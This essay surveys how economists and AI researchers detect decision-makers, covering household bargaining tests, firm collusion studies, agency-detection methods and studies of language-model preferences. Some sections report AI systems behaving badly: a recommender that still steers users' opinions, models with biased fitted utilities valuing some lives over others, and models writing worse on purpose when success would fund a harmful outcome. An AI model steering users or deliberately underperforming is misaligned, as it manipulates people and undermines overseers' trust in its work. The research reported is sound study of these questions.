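Browning and Chiappori applied the test to Canadian households. According to *The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010), they did not reject symmetry for single men or single women but rejected it very clearly for couples without children. The couples' purchases did fit a rank-one deviation from symmetry.

The comparison with single people matters because symmetry can also fail when the economist chooses the wrong formula for demand or groups the goods badly. Such errors should affect single people too, but symmetry held for them.

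Kapan's 2009 study of Turkish households found the same pattern. High inflation had changed relative prices considerably, which makes a failure of symmetry easier to detect. Traditional rural families were an exception, since their purchases were consistent with a single decision maker. One person may decide everything in these families, or several people may have settled on weights that don't change with prices. The test can't distinguish these cases because it detects a second person only if that person's influence varies.

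For the same reason, the rank gives only a minimum number of decision makers. Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2008), in *Are Children Decision-Makers Within the Household?*, used it to test whether grown children who live with their parents have a say. They studied British households with two adults and one child aged 16 or over, and concluded that it may be wrong to leave daughters, and children aged 16 to 21, out of the decision-making. The 2011 published version reports that the data are consistent with the children being decision makers. This doesn't show that they are, but it does count against the usual assumption that only the parents decide.

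The test assumes that households use their resources efficiently. A couple who waste resources can break the rank-one condition, and an economist might then count three decision makers instead of two. Some families do seem to waste resources. In the 1990s Christopher Udry compared plots farmed by husbands and wives in the same households in Burkina Faso. The households put less labour and fertilizer into the wives' plots, and could have grown about 6% more by dividing them better between plots.

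Efficiency is also hard to test because price data that could reject it are scarce. Economists therefore often use distribution factors, such as divorce laws and the local ratio of men to women, which affect the partners' relative power but not their tastes or joint budget. If the household is efficient, these factors affect spending only through μ, so they must all change different purchases in the same proportions. Suppose a new divorce law raises a couple's spending on women's clothes by £4 a month and cuts spending on alcohol by £2. If a change in the local sex ratio raises spending on women's clothes by £2, it must then cut spending on alcohol by £1.

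This test can reject efficiency only if the economist has at least two distribution factors to compare. The economist must also be sure that none of them affects tastes directly. Couples have passed tests of the efficient model, but Browning and colleagues admit that powerful tests have been difficult to devise. The evidence that couples decide efficiently is therefore weaker than the evidence that they do not act as a single agent.

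### Paying the mother instead of the father

A simpler test, which doesn't need price changes, is whether a couple's spending depends on which of them receives the money. If they are a single agent with fixed preferences, who receives it shouldn't affect their spending, a property economists call income pooling.

Many studies have found that spending varies with each partner's share of the income. Duncan Thomas found in 1990 that children in Brazil were healthier when their mother had a larger share of the family's unearned income. But women who plan further ahead may save more, and so have more unearned income later, and may also spend more on their children. The correlation would then be due to differences between women and would not be evidence about who makes the decisions. Browning and colleagues also suspect that journals have been reluctant to publish studies that find no effect.

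A change in the law avoids the first of these problems, because families don't choose it. Until April 1977, British parents received much of their support for children through tax allowances, which mostly raised the father's take-home pay. The government then replaced the old scheme with a tax-free child benefit paid to the mother. For a family with two children, the benefit was worth about 8% of average male earnings.

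In a 1997 study, Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales compared spending before and after the change. They looked at clothing because surveys record spending on men's, women's and children's clothes separately. Spending on both women's and children's clothes rose significantly relative to spending on men's clothes.

The reform moved money between parents, but it also substantially raised some families' incomes, which could have changed what they bought even if they were single agents. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that childless couples, who received no child benefit, also began to spend relatively more on women's clothing, so something else, such as fashion or women's growing earnings, might have caused the change. Hotchkiss concluded that the evidence could not rule out either pooling or bargaining.

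In a 2008 paper, Jennifer Ward-Batts used records of individual households instead of the group averages used in earlier studies, and looked at many more goods. She found that mothers and children gained at fathers' expense, and that childless couples showed no similar change. Browning and colleagues find this convincing, and add that the timing of the change Hotchkiss reported doesn't match the reform. The individual records are better evidence than the averages, so the original conclusion probably stands.

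Even so, a single, inconsistent agent might have reacted to the name of the payment. Someone who keeps money for different purposes in separate mental accounts may spend a "child benefit" on children because of its name. Peter Kooreman found some evidence of such labelling in the Netherlands in 2000, though Blow, Walker and Zhu (2006), in *Who benefits from Child Benefit?*, point out that his evidence depended on a change in the benefit that almost coincided with a switch from paying fathers to paying mothers. A label that mentions children also doesn't explain why British women got more clothes.

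Blow and colleagues' own results make it harder to assume that mothers spend the benefit on their children, as the government intended. They studied changes in its value between 1980 and 2000. Couples with one child spent more than half of each extra pound on alcohol, but only when the change was unexpected. Blow and colleagues infer that parents keep spending on their children steady and absorb unexpected gains and losses themselves. Because the benefit went to the mother throughout, the study doesn't test whether the parents are one agent.

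Esther Duflo's (2003) study of pensions in South Africa avoids the problem of labels. The government extended an old-age pension to many black South Africans, and in some families only one grandparent qualified. The health of girls in the family improved greatly when a grandmother received the pension but did not change significantly when a grandfather did.

Britain unintentionally repeated its experiment in 2003, when the government split a tax credit for low-paid families. The credit had usually come with the father's wages, but the part for children now went to their main carer. By October, 87% of these payments to couples went to women. Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, compared low-income families with middle-income ones, whom the change affected less. The poorer families spent relatively more on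 toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling and on maintenance payments, which often support a man's children from an earlier relationship.

The largest effects were on things the whole family uses. The 2014 version of Fisher's paper reports more spending on the home and less on holidays. Fisher suggests that a partner who thinks he may leave has more reason to prefer a holiday, which is over in two weeks, to a new kitchen, which lasts. A household that acted as a single agent would have no such conflict between partners. The result depends on the assumption that spending in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the reform. Fisher checked this by repeating the analysis as if the reform had happened at other times, and found no significant effects.

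Together, these studies are strong evidence that many couples are not single agents with fixed preferences. Efficient and inefficient couples would both respond to who gets the money, so this response is not evidence that couples decide efficiently.

Income pooling doesn't show that a couple is one agent either. Suppose that Ann and Bob make separate decisions, but both pay towards the rent. If £10 of income moves from Bob to Ann, Bob can pay £10 less rent and Ann £10 more. Each then has the same amount left for everything else as before, so the household's spending doesn't change and the couple passes the test for a single decision maker, even though they decide separately.

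Once economists accept that a household has two decision makers, they can estimate how the partners divide their money. From data on how much each partner works, they can learn that an extra £10 of household income raises Ann's share by £4, but not whether her share started at £100 or £200. To learn the level, they need further assumptions or data on goods that only one partner uses. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) uses men's and women's clothing to estimate each adult's share of household resources, which older measures of inequality assumed to be equal.

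### Two products, one owner or two

Firms are easier to test than couples in one respect, because an economist can assume that they all want profit. The economist still has to work out whose profit each decision serves, since two rival products can belong to the same company and two companies can act together as a cartel.

Suppose that two products, A and B, cost nothing to make, and that each sells

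10 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other's price)

If A has its own owner, that owner chooses p_A to maximize p_A(10 − 2p_A + p_B). Setting the derivative to zero gives

10 − 4p_A + p_B = 0

The owner of B faces the same problem, so both charge 10/3, or about 3.33. If one person owns both, raising the price of A also brings in customers for B, which the owner now counts as a gain. The condition becomes

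10 − 4p_A + 2p_B = 0

and both prices are 5. An economist who knows the demand and knows that production is free can therefore read the number of owners from the price.

This fails if the cost is unknown. Two separate owners whose products each cost 2.5 to make would also charge 5, and would sell the same amounts as one owner with no costs. No amount of sales data could distinguish the two cases while costs and demand stayed the same.

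One solution is to find out the cost from the firm's accounts. Another is to wait for something to change it. Suppose the government puts a tax of 1 on each unit of A and none on B:

| Owners | Cost before tax | Price before tax | Price of A after | Price of B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 3.33 | 3.87 | 3.47 |
| One | 0 | 5 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| Two | 2.5 | 5 | 5.53 | 5.13 |

When A becomes more expensive, a separate owner of B raises B's price, because some of A's customers will now pay more for B. A joint owner has the same reason to raise B's price, but also has less reason to keep it high to protect sales of A, because each sale of A now earns less. In this example the two effects cancel exactly, so a joint owner leaves B's price unchanged. An economist can therefore tell from B's price alone whether there are one or two owners, without knowing what either product costs to make.

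The exact cancellation depends on demand being a straight line. With a different demand curve, a joint owner might change the price of B as well, so the economist has to estimate demand before drawing a conclusion.

### Cars and breakfast cereal

In real markets, economists usually estimate demand first. They then calculate the profit margin that owners would choose under each possible ownership arrangement, and subtract it from the price to find the implied cost. An arrangement is less credible if its implied costs don't match accounting records, or if they move with things that should have no effect on costs.

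In 1987, Timothy Bresnahan used an early form of this method to explain an unusual year in the American car industry. Manufacturers made nearly eight million cars in 1955, but fewer than six million in both 1954 and 1956. Prices for cars of the same quality were also lower in 1955, and Bresnahan suspected a price war.

Bresnahan placed the car models on a single scale of quality, with each competing mainly against its neighbours on the scale. If companies compete, a car should sell for little more than it costs to make when its neighbours belong to rivals, but it can have a larger margin when they come from the same company. If the companies act as a cartel, who owns the neighbours doesn't affect the margin. He also considered a version in which every model competes with every other, even within one company.

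The cartel model fitted best in 1954 and 1956, and the model of competing companies fitted best in 1955. So the unit that maximized profit seems to have switched from the whole industry to each company and back, although the companies themselves hadn't changed. This conclusion depends on whether a single scale of quality describes well how people choose cars and what cars cost to build.

Companies that expect rivals to punish a price cut may each find it most profitable to keep prices at the level a single owner would choose. The industry then behaves like one agent because of an equilibrium among several agents. Cartel-level prices are therefore not evidence that anyone met to agree on them.

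Aviv Nevo compared the same three units in the American breakfast cereal industry in 2001, using sales of 25 brands in dozens of cities. A few companies dominated the industry, and critics had long accused them of keeping prices high together. Nevo calculated the typical margin, as a share of the price, that each unit would choose:

| Unit that maximizes profit | Median margin |
|---|---|
| Each brand separately | 35.8% |
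| Each company, across all its brands | 42.2% |
| All the companies together | 72.6% |

The margin estimated from accounting data was about 46%. Nevo concluded that the companies were competing, and that their margins were high because customers were attached to particular brands and each company owned several of them. The accounting estimate is rough, but it is much closer to the 35.8% predicted if each brand set its own price than to the 72.6% predicted for a cartel. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a cartel than for treating the company, rather than the brand, as the decision maker.

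A merger lets economists observe a change in the number of owners. In 2008 the brewers Miller and Coors combined their American businesses. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg reported in 2017 that beer prices then rose abruptly, and that Anheuser-Busch, which was not part of the merger, raised its prices too. Competition alone would lead Anheuser-Busch to raise its prices somewhat, just as the separate owner of B in the example charges more when A becomes more expensive. But prices were 6% to 8% higher than they would have been if the merged company and Anheuser-Busch had simply competed.

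The two companies therefore seem to have behaved partly as a single decision maker. This conclusion depends on the assumption that Anheuser-Busch's costs did not rise more at the time of the merger than those of brewers who imported their beer. If they did, some of what looks like cooperation only reflects higher production costs.

### Firms with the same shareholders

Companies might also act partly as a single agent because the same people own them. Large investment funds hold shares in most big American companies, including direct competitors. An investor who owns equal parts of two competitors gains nothing when one cuts its price and takes customers from the other.

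Economists represent this with a weight, κ, that each firm puts on its rival's profit. In the two-product example with no costs, each firm then charges

p = 10/(3 − κ)

The firms act as two separate agents and charge 3.33 when κ is 0, but act as one agent and charge 5 when κ is 1. For values in between, their behavior falls between these two cases, with a price of 4 when κ is 0.5.

Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated these weights for the largest American companies, assuming that managers serve shareholders in line with their holdings. The average weight rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017. In the example, that increase would raise the price from 3.57 to 4.35. If managers really behaved this way, treating competing companies as separate agents would make little sense.

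Economists dispute whether companies with common shareholders put weight on their rivals' profits. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that common shareholders had raised US air fares by 3% to 7%, but later researchers who reexamined the data attributed the pattern to other causes. In 2021 Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson tested the idea on breakfast cereal, where the weights calculated from shareholdings differ between companies and over time. Kellogg's largest shareholder, for example, was a charitable foundation. A model in which each company maximized only its own profit fitted prices better than one in which companies also put the calculated weights on their rivals' profits.

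This result supports Nevo's choice of the company as the unit, at least for cereal. But the test rejects only one formula for turning shareholdings into weights on rivals' profits. Shareholders may still have some influence, since managers could give those profits a small weight that doesn't follow the formula.

### When no candidate is exactly right

Testing each candidate arrangement of owners on its own can mislead, because an estimate of demand is never perfect. With enough data, even a small error in the estimate will lead the economist to reject every arrangement, including the true one. In *Testing Firm Conduct* (2024), Marco Duarte, Lorenzo Magnolfi and colleagues recommend comparing the candidates with each other to see which fits significantly better. A small error is then less likely to rule out the true arrangement.

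If the data barely distinguish two candidates, one may appear to win by chance, so Duarte and colleagues provide a way to check whether the data are informative enough. The comparison also covers only the candidates on the economist's list. If two companies coordinate in some cities and compete in others, but the list contains only full competition and a full cartel, the candidate that fits better will still be wrong.

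In another 2024 paper, Adam Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues explain which data can distinguish two candidates. The candidates must imply that prices respond differently to costs, as one owner and two owners did when the government taxed A. If both would pass on a cost increase in the same way, a larger sample won't help, and the economist has to find another kind of change or look at who owns the firms.

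## Detecting agents in artificial systems

An economist who wants to know how many owners two products have must wait for a tax or a merger, but researchers can often rerun an artificial system under different conditions as many times as they like. They have used such reruns to look for agents without starting from a list of candidates.

### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent under this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

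Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore wins the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and heading left with probability 0.30, so the mouse heads right.

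The model's three ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism for each variable, which is the rule that produces it from whatever comes before it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side.

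1. Change one mechanism at a time and see which others respond. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, heading right wins it with probability 0.30, and a mouse that has learned this heads left. It also heads left if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen square only 25% of the time. The researcher draws an arrow to the policy from the ice and another from the cheese.
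2. Find out which arrow points from a goal. Suppose the mouse now gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up. It stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to something else. The cheese leads to nothing further in this model, so the mouse must have been responding to it for its own sake.
3. Check that the policy responds because of its effects. If the researcher moves the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, it stops responding to where the cheese is. The choice is therefore a decision, and the cheese is its goal.

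The mouse has to be able to learn about each change, so the researcher keeps the change in place over many trials and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. *Discovering Agents* proves that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, such as that agents always choose optimally and break ties the same way every time.

The method can reveal an aim that designers did not intend. Some researchers proposed training a recommendation system on clicks predicted by a model of each user, instead of on real clicks, so that the system would gain nothing by changing users' opinions. But designers usually build such a model from past data. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the system's policy. By the adaptation test, the system is still influencing people in a goal-directed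 way.

### Where the agent begins and ends

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will not adapt and will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error. The learned policy is frozen once training ends and generally would not adapt if its actions had different effects, but the training process would.

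A language model, a program trained to continue text, is a harder case. Its internal settings are usually fixed too, but its answers may change when a user describes new consequences in the prompt.

The number of agents the procedure finds also depends on which variables the researcher includes. One common learning program has two parts, a critic that estimates the reward from each action and an actor that picks the action with the highest estimate. The procedure finds two agents, because the critic adapts to improve its accuracy and the actor adapts to follow the critic's estimates. If the researcher leaves out the critic and records only the action, its effects and the reward, the procedure finds one agent pursuing reward. Both descriptions are accurate. A diagram with the critic as the only agent would be inaccurate, because it implies that the program has no incentive to influence its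 surroundings, when the two parts together do have one.

Leaving out a variable can also misplace a goal. Without the cheese in the model, the mouse's position would look like what it wants.

The method has trouble telling apart agents who want the same thing. When a person and a robot share a utility function, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers regard this as an error to fix in later work. Economists likewise have trouble distinguishing a couple from a single decision-maker when the weights on the partners' utilities never change.

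A commenter on the researchers' online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that a mechanism nobody can alter, or observe separately from its effects, is a product of the modeller's imagination. This is a serious problem for applying the method to people or markets, but less serious for software, where researchers can set most of the mechanisms themselves.

### Agent or device

An older proposal needs no experiments. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, perhaps with some errors, while an agent pursues a goal, also with some errors. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

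P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test case is a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons. The probability of a path is an average over all the rules under the device explanation, and over all the goals under the agent explanation. The odds below follow from the results.

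| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon that is hard to reach, in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | about 12 to 1 |

An agent can therefore be quite inefficient, or change goals, and still be recognisable. On one path the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device explanation accounted for this path better than an agent with a fixed goal did, but much worse than an agent that could switch goals. Each switch makes the explanation less probable, so a modeller can't rescue a bad explanation by adding switches without limit. Economists who explain puzzling choices by adding another self face no such penalty unless they build one into the model.

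Kenton and colleagues object that when a system makes only one simple choice, such as left or right, describing its goal can't be shorter than describing the choice. They also object that because the comparison uses only what a system actually does, it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. The result depends on the list of goals, too. The comparison classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but no goal on the list involved walls.

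The two methods can disagree about the same program. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues say there is a strong case for describing such a network as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its numerical settings. Once those settings are frozen, the network would generally fail the adaptation test, since it would keep playing the same moves if the rules for winning changed. Describing it as an agent is therefore useful to someone about to play against it, but anyone planning to change the rules should rely on the adaptation test.

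### Whether agency is in the eye of the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every test for agency depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. The observer has to make a commitment before checking any of these properties, and Abel and colleagues call the set of commitments a reference frame.

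Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how the observer describes it. The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick could be at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the model, as in the example of the actor and critic. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits some goal, as does the stone rolling downhill, so the observer has to decide which goals count as meaningful. A program with a fixed rule for responding to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

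*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) looks at how different sciences make these commitments. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Hallgren regards this as a way of compressing a description, and thinks researchers choose it because it predicts what they are interested in.

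Hallgren's leading example is slime mould, a single-celled organism without a brain that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. In his account, control theorists describe it as a network of feedback loops, each correcting the gap between the current density of the organism's tissue and a target. Their model needs no memory or planning, and they count this as a minimal kind of agency. Developmental biologists say its regions have local goals that add up to a goal for the whole organism. Computer scientists see an optimization procedure with no agent, and cognitive scientists deny that it is an agent because it has no mental picture of the maze. The cognitive scientists' account also implies that the mould will not transfer what it learned in one maze to another, while the biologists expect it to adapt to unfamiliar disturbances. Hallgren concludes that each account works in some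 contexts and none is simply wrong.

Abel and colleagues' argument shows only that an observer needs a frame, not that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they claim. A train's speed depends on whether you measure it from the platform or from another train, but a measurement from the platform can still be wrong. Similarly, once a researcher has chosen the variables for the mouse, the experiment could still show that the mouse ignores the cheese.

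A purpose can also make one frame better than another. An engineer replacing a heater needs to know that the old thermostat won't adapt, while a rival manufacturer predicting next year's thermostats needs a frame that includes the designers. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible principle, which is close to Ross's condition that treating something as an agent must improve predictions. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on the purpose, and two people with different purposes can disagree without either being wrong. The choice is arbitrary only when two frames serve the same purpose equally well.

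### Asking language models what they prefer

The economist's test of consistency is easy to run on language models because the models can answer thousands of questions about what they prefer. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT's budget decisions were more coherent than those of human subjects.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), the largest early study, asked 23 models which of two possible outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from 500 short descriptions written for the study, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and they answered each question many times, with the options in both orders.

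Because the answers varied, the researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome moves randomly around an average. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If x averages 1 unit more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, a model should choose x 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the closer the model comes to having a single utility function.

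Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a preference cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also included values that no developer would have wanted. In those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

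They describe most of their data as stated preferences. The models' answers did not affect anyone's life or property, whereas a shopper who picks tea goes home with tea. Averaging over the two orders of the options also hides dependence on order, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all the options.

### Several rankings in one model

Earlier research found that models' judgments shift with the wording of a question, the order of the options and even their labels. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such effects explain the remaining inconsistency. They had seven openly available models compare every pair of items from lists of 50, using four wordings of the question and both orders of the items. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with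 the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

The test is stricter than counting cycles. If a model has one noisy ranking and picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, it should pick A over C at least 90% of the time. A rate of 60% breaks this rule even though it creates no cycle.

In nearly all cases, the models broke the rule far more often than a single noisy ranking would allow, and significant inconsistency remained even when the wording and order stayed fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. These results don't contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because this test is more sensitive and these models were fairly small.

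Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several rankings, in which one ranking governs each answer. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". The mixture usually predicted answers on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, so its success isn't due only to the flexibility gained by adding agents.

Chawla and colleagues' own results are a good reason not to treat each ranking as an agent. The best fit for Gemma 4 31B was a single ranking of people to sacrifice but about three rankings of jokes, so if each ranking were an agent, the number of agents in the model would depend on the topic. Several models also needed more than one ranking of cities by population. Denver was the third-largest American city in some of one model's rankings and 41st in its main one. Those rankings show confusion about Denver's population, not the presence of two agents who disagree about it.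 Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and say only that the models behave as if they had several orderings.

Gemma 4 31B's answers about city populations fitted one ranking, but they don't show that it wants cities to be large. Similarly, consistent answers to "which would you prefer?" are evidence of a stable ranking, but a ranking can exist without anything acting on it.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found further inconsistencies when they asked models to estimate what a person would pay for things. A person who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase should also pay $10 to swap the vase for the lamp. No single utility function reproduced the models' answers, although the models were judging somebody else's preferences.

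*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as pleasurable instead of practical. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect. People respond to such cues too, so this doesn't count against models in particular, but a preference ranking measured under one description may not hold under another.

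### From answers to behaviour

Based on the adaptation test, a better experiment would be to change what a model's work will lead to and see whether the work changes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran almost exactly this experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, though they did not present it as a test for agents.

They first fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which was high in the model's ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Other models judged each pair without being told which piece went with which outcome.

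| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The models could write better, since they did when told to try hard, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly did not improve their writing. For these tasks, the ranking was not a goal in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

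By contrast, the models wrote worse when success would pay for something harmful. They may have been responding to the consequence, or just to unpleasant words in the prompt. The third step of the mouse experiment could distinguish these explanations. If the sponsor will pay regardless of what the model writes, a model responding to the consequence has no reason to write badly.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard one-off preference tests than in strategic games. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. These estimates described the models' later behavior much better than the models' stated preferences did.

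Some evidence suggests that models act for the sake of outcomes. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked on a task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. The evidence as a whole supports treating a model as an agent for some tasks and not for others, as with an ant colony. A ranking fitted to a model's answers predicts its other answers well, but researchers have to test whether it also predicts the model's actions for each kind of action.

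### Model, prompt or character

Even where the preferences are coherent, it isn't obvious whose they are. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each answer independently, so a model could not use its earlier answers to stay consistent. The consistency must come from what the samples shared: the trained model, the prompt, and the default character of a helpful assistant that developers train most chatbots to adopt.

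The preferences depend on both the prompt and the model. Zhou and Ackerman's models gave different rankings when asked the same kind of question, so the prompt can't be the only source. Mazeika and colleagues had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and fitted a separate set of utilities to each. If the preferences belonged to the model alone, it would have had more than 30 conflicting sets.

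Evidence from inside the models falls between these positions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activity. The researchers fitted it to the assistant's preferences and then gave the model other characters to play. The probe still partly predicted the new characters' preferences, so the characters seem to share some of the internal mechanism behind them. The match was incomplete, and the researchers concluded that the characters don't represent their preferences in exactly the same way.

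A ranking therefore most naturally belongs to a model playing a particular character. The same model can play many characters, and each character helps determine what the model ranks highly. If a new prompt replaces the character, the ranking may change even though the model has not, and Ross's definition would then count a different agent.

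## Choosing the unit when economists model AI

One program that plays many characters can look like many agents. Companies now also run many copies of one program on a single task, and it is just as unclear how many agents the copies count as.

In November 2026 Anthropic described how a team of 1,000 copies of a Claude model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, calls each copy an agent. An economist would have to show that a copy is an agent before calling it one, so "instance" is a more neutral name for a running copy with its own context and task.

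One instance was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the usual route, some definitions and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. The lead had to divide up and assign the work. Each instance ran on its own virtual machine, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes.

An economist modeling this project could treat the team as 1,000 agents, as one agent, or as equipment that turns electricity into proofs, with Anthropic as the only agent. The last choice is enough to predict how much computing power Anthropic will buy. But if the economist wants to predict what the team will do when one route to the theorem fails, it is simpler to treat the team as a single agent that wants the theorem proved and will try another route.

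Neither model explains the failures before the earlier proof, which Anthropic published in September. Dozens of instances wrote that proof in 11 days under a researcher's direction. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. To explain this, an economist has to model the instances separately, with different information, even though they all have the same goal.

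Recent papers use different counting rules. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models populations of AI systems that launch or recruit more systems. It counts a controller and its subagents as one unit when they act as one system. By that rule, the Fermat team counts as one unit, but the team that lost track of its project might not.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses a wider unit that includes the language model, the software around it, its surroundings, and the person or institution that gives it authority. It does so because changing the commands available to a language model can change the results even if the model stays the same. But this unit is little help to an economist who wants to know whether the system serves its user, because the unit includes the user.

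Counting products doesn't settle how many agents there are either. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so the two can respond differently to the same request. They count as two agents if an agent is defined by its choices, but as one if it is defined by the source of those choices.

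### Capital, delegate or agent

Economists have mostly modelled AI as a tool, which makes it a kind of capital, like a lorry or an oven. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates it from other machines. In simplified form, output is

Y = F(K, L, Λ)

where K is physical capital, L is human labour and Λ is artificial labour. Artificial labour does tasks that would otherwise need workers, but people can own it, copy it and accumulate it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI in much the same way. The AI in such a model has no preferences and makes no choices. The model can still predict who gains, because the payment for an automated task goes to an owner instead of a worker.

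An economist who models AI without preferences still has to decide what it can do. Markus' Academy's *Introducing AI Agents* summarises a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which workers take on projects and pass the problems they can't solve to someone more knowledgeable. If AI can take on projects itself, it competes with less knowledgeable workers, and the most knowledgeable gain because they have more helpers to supervise. If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable gain because they get stuck most often, but total output is lower.

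The model implies that no firm will put AI managers in charge of AI workers, because all the copies know the same things and a manager can't solve a problem that a worker can't. But the Fermat team had an AI lead in charge of AI workers. The lead was useful because somebody had to divide up the work, a job the model leaves out.

A second approach treats AI as a delegate that acts for a person or firm, called the principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that someone who has a program compare the prices of gas grills wants the grill and doesn't enjoy watching the comparison, so the model uses that person's utility function. The delegate can still choose badly, either because its principal can't describe everything they want or because it misunderstands what they say. Shahidi and colleagues expect fewer such problems for people selling a home, who care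 mainly about price and speed, than for people buying one, who may care about dozens of things.

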